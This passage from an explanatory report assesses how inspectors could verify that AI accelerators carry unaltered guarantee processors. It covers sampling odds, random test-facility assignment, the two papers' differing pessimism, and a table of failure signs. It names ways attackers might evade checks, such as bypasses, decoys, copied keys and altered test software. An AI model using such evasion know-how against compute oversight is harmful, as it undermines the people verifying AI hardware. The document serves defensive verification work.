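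The 63% chance of detection also assumes that the tests detect every compromised device in the sample. If they detect only 80% of them, the chance falls to 55%. If only imaging can reveal the change and the laboratory images a tenth of the sample, the chance falls to about 10%. Sampling 3 devices in 1,000 and imaging all of them would raise it to 95%. Larger attacks are much easier to catch. If 10,000 devices were compromised, a sample taken at the original rate would almost certainly include at least one.

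Assigning each processor to a random test facility protects against a corrupt facility. Suppose one of ten facilities passes whatever it receives. If a compromised batch of 1,000 processors is sent to a single random facility, it has a 1 in 10 chance of going to the corrupt one. If each processor is assigned separately, about 900 of them will go to honest facilities. This doesn't help against a trojan with a rare trigger, though, because the honest facilities would probably pass it too.

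After sale, inspectors would visit randomly chosen devices to confirm that the registered owner still had them and that nobody had tampered with them. The devices could also log when they were switched off, and the owner would have to explain the gaps. For existing data centres, Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors count the chips and install cameras to ensure that none leave. They say such physical inspections could begin immediately.

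### How much confidence is achievable

Aarne and Petrie call their checks "largely independent layers". An attacker would have to alter several factory machines without the overseers noticing, corrupt the random assignment, and hope that the final sample missed the altered devices or that the images didn't reveal the change. They conclude that even an imperfect version would probably keep production from being the weakest link. But a backdoor in the approved design would pass every layer, and so might a change that neither the tests nor the images can detect.

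In their RAND working paper, Baker and colleagues seem much more pessimistic, writing that on-chip verification "faces severe, unsolved hardware security challenges". A hardware security expert told them that researchers had broken the protection of every hardware security module they obtained. They also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities made public in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies.

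The two papers agree more than these conclusions suggest, because they address different questions. Aarne and Petrie ask whether someone could corrupt the manufacture of a design that everyone has approved. Most of the failures Baker and colleagues list are weaknesses in genuine products. An attacker could defeat a chip with such a weakness even if the chip were present, connected and unaltered. Aarne and Petrie rely on a separate international review to find design flaws, and they don't expect the first enclosures to be perfectly tamper-proof.

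Baker and colleagues are also describing different hardware, namely security features inside a fast, proprietary AI chip whose maker has commercial reasons to put performance and early release ahead of security. They class devices like the guarantee processor as off-chip and say that these can avoid some of these conflicts. But they expect both on-chip features and off-chip devices to remain possible to circumvent until research makes substantial progress.

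A separate processor can be small, simple and open to inspection, which should make it easier to confirm that it is present and unaltered. Confirming that it is connected may be harder because, as Petrie and Aarne note, an attacker could more easily separate a retrofitted device from its accelerator.

Aarne and Petrie assume that states will cooperate and that overseers will be in the factory before production starts, whereas Baker and colleagues also consider chips that already exist. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Petrie and Aarne estimate that, once a manufacturer starts work, accelerators with built-in guarantee hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development.

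Baker and colleagues' assumptions are closer to the truth for the lot of 100,000 finished accelerators, especially if the regulator distrusts the designer. Aarne and Petrie's optimism would be more reasonable for a later generation of chips with a standard guarantee processor and overseers in the factory from the start.

### Signs of failure and their likely causes

A single failed chip usually has several possible explanations, so the inspector should look for patterns across the lot. Recording the bench, operator, time, temperature, firmware version and serial number for every test makes those patterns visible. Environmental changes, ageing test fixtures and shifts in the manufacturing process could each look like cheating, and Thummala and colleagues warn that all three can make recalibration necessary.

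| What the inspector sees | Likely harmless cause | Likely serious cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every chip fails the same test | The test has a mistake, or the declaration describes an older version | The masks lack the feature | Check the version, then image one chip |
| Most flags come from one test bench | A worn socket or loose probe | Somebody has tampered with the bench | Exchange chips between benches |
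| Most flags come from one range of serial numbers | A shift in the manufacturing process | A second mask set or different fuse settings | Read the fuses and image a chip from that range |
| Scores drift over several weeks | An ageing fixture or a warmer room | The prover is supplying different chips after learning the procedure | Measure the working standards again |
| Chips pass the logic and power tests but keep calculating without a licence | The licence had not really expired | A decoy or a bypass | Force the licence signal to 0, then trace the wire |
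| The images match the layout, but the fingerprints form two groups | Two firmware versions, or different disabled units | Some chips come from masks that the ten images missed | Image chips from both groups |
| One gate differs from the layout in one image | Dirt or image noise | An altered gate | Image the same gate on another chip |
| Two chips report the same identity | A mistake in the register | Somebody has copied a private key | Send both chips fresh challenges at the same moment |
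| The tests flag almost no chips, when about 500 false alarms were likely | The tests make fewer errors than expected | The prover knows the pass limits or has altered the test software | Add known bad chips to the lot without telling the operators |
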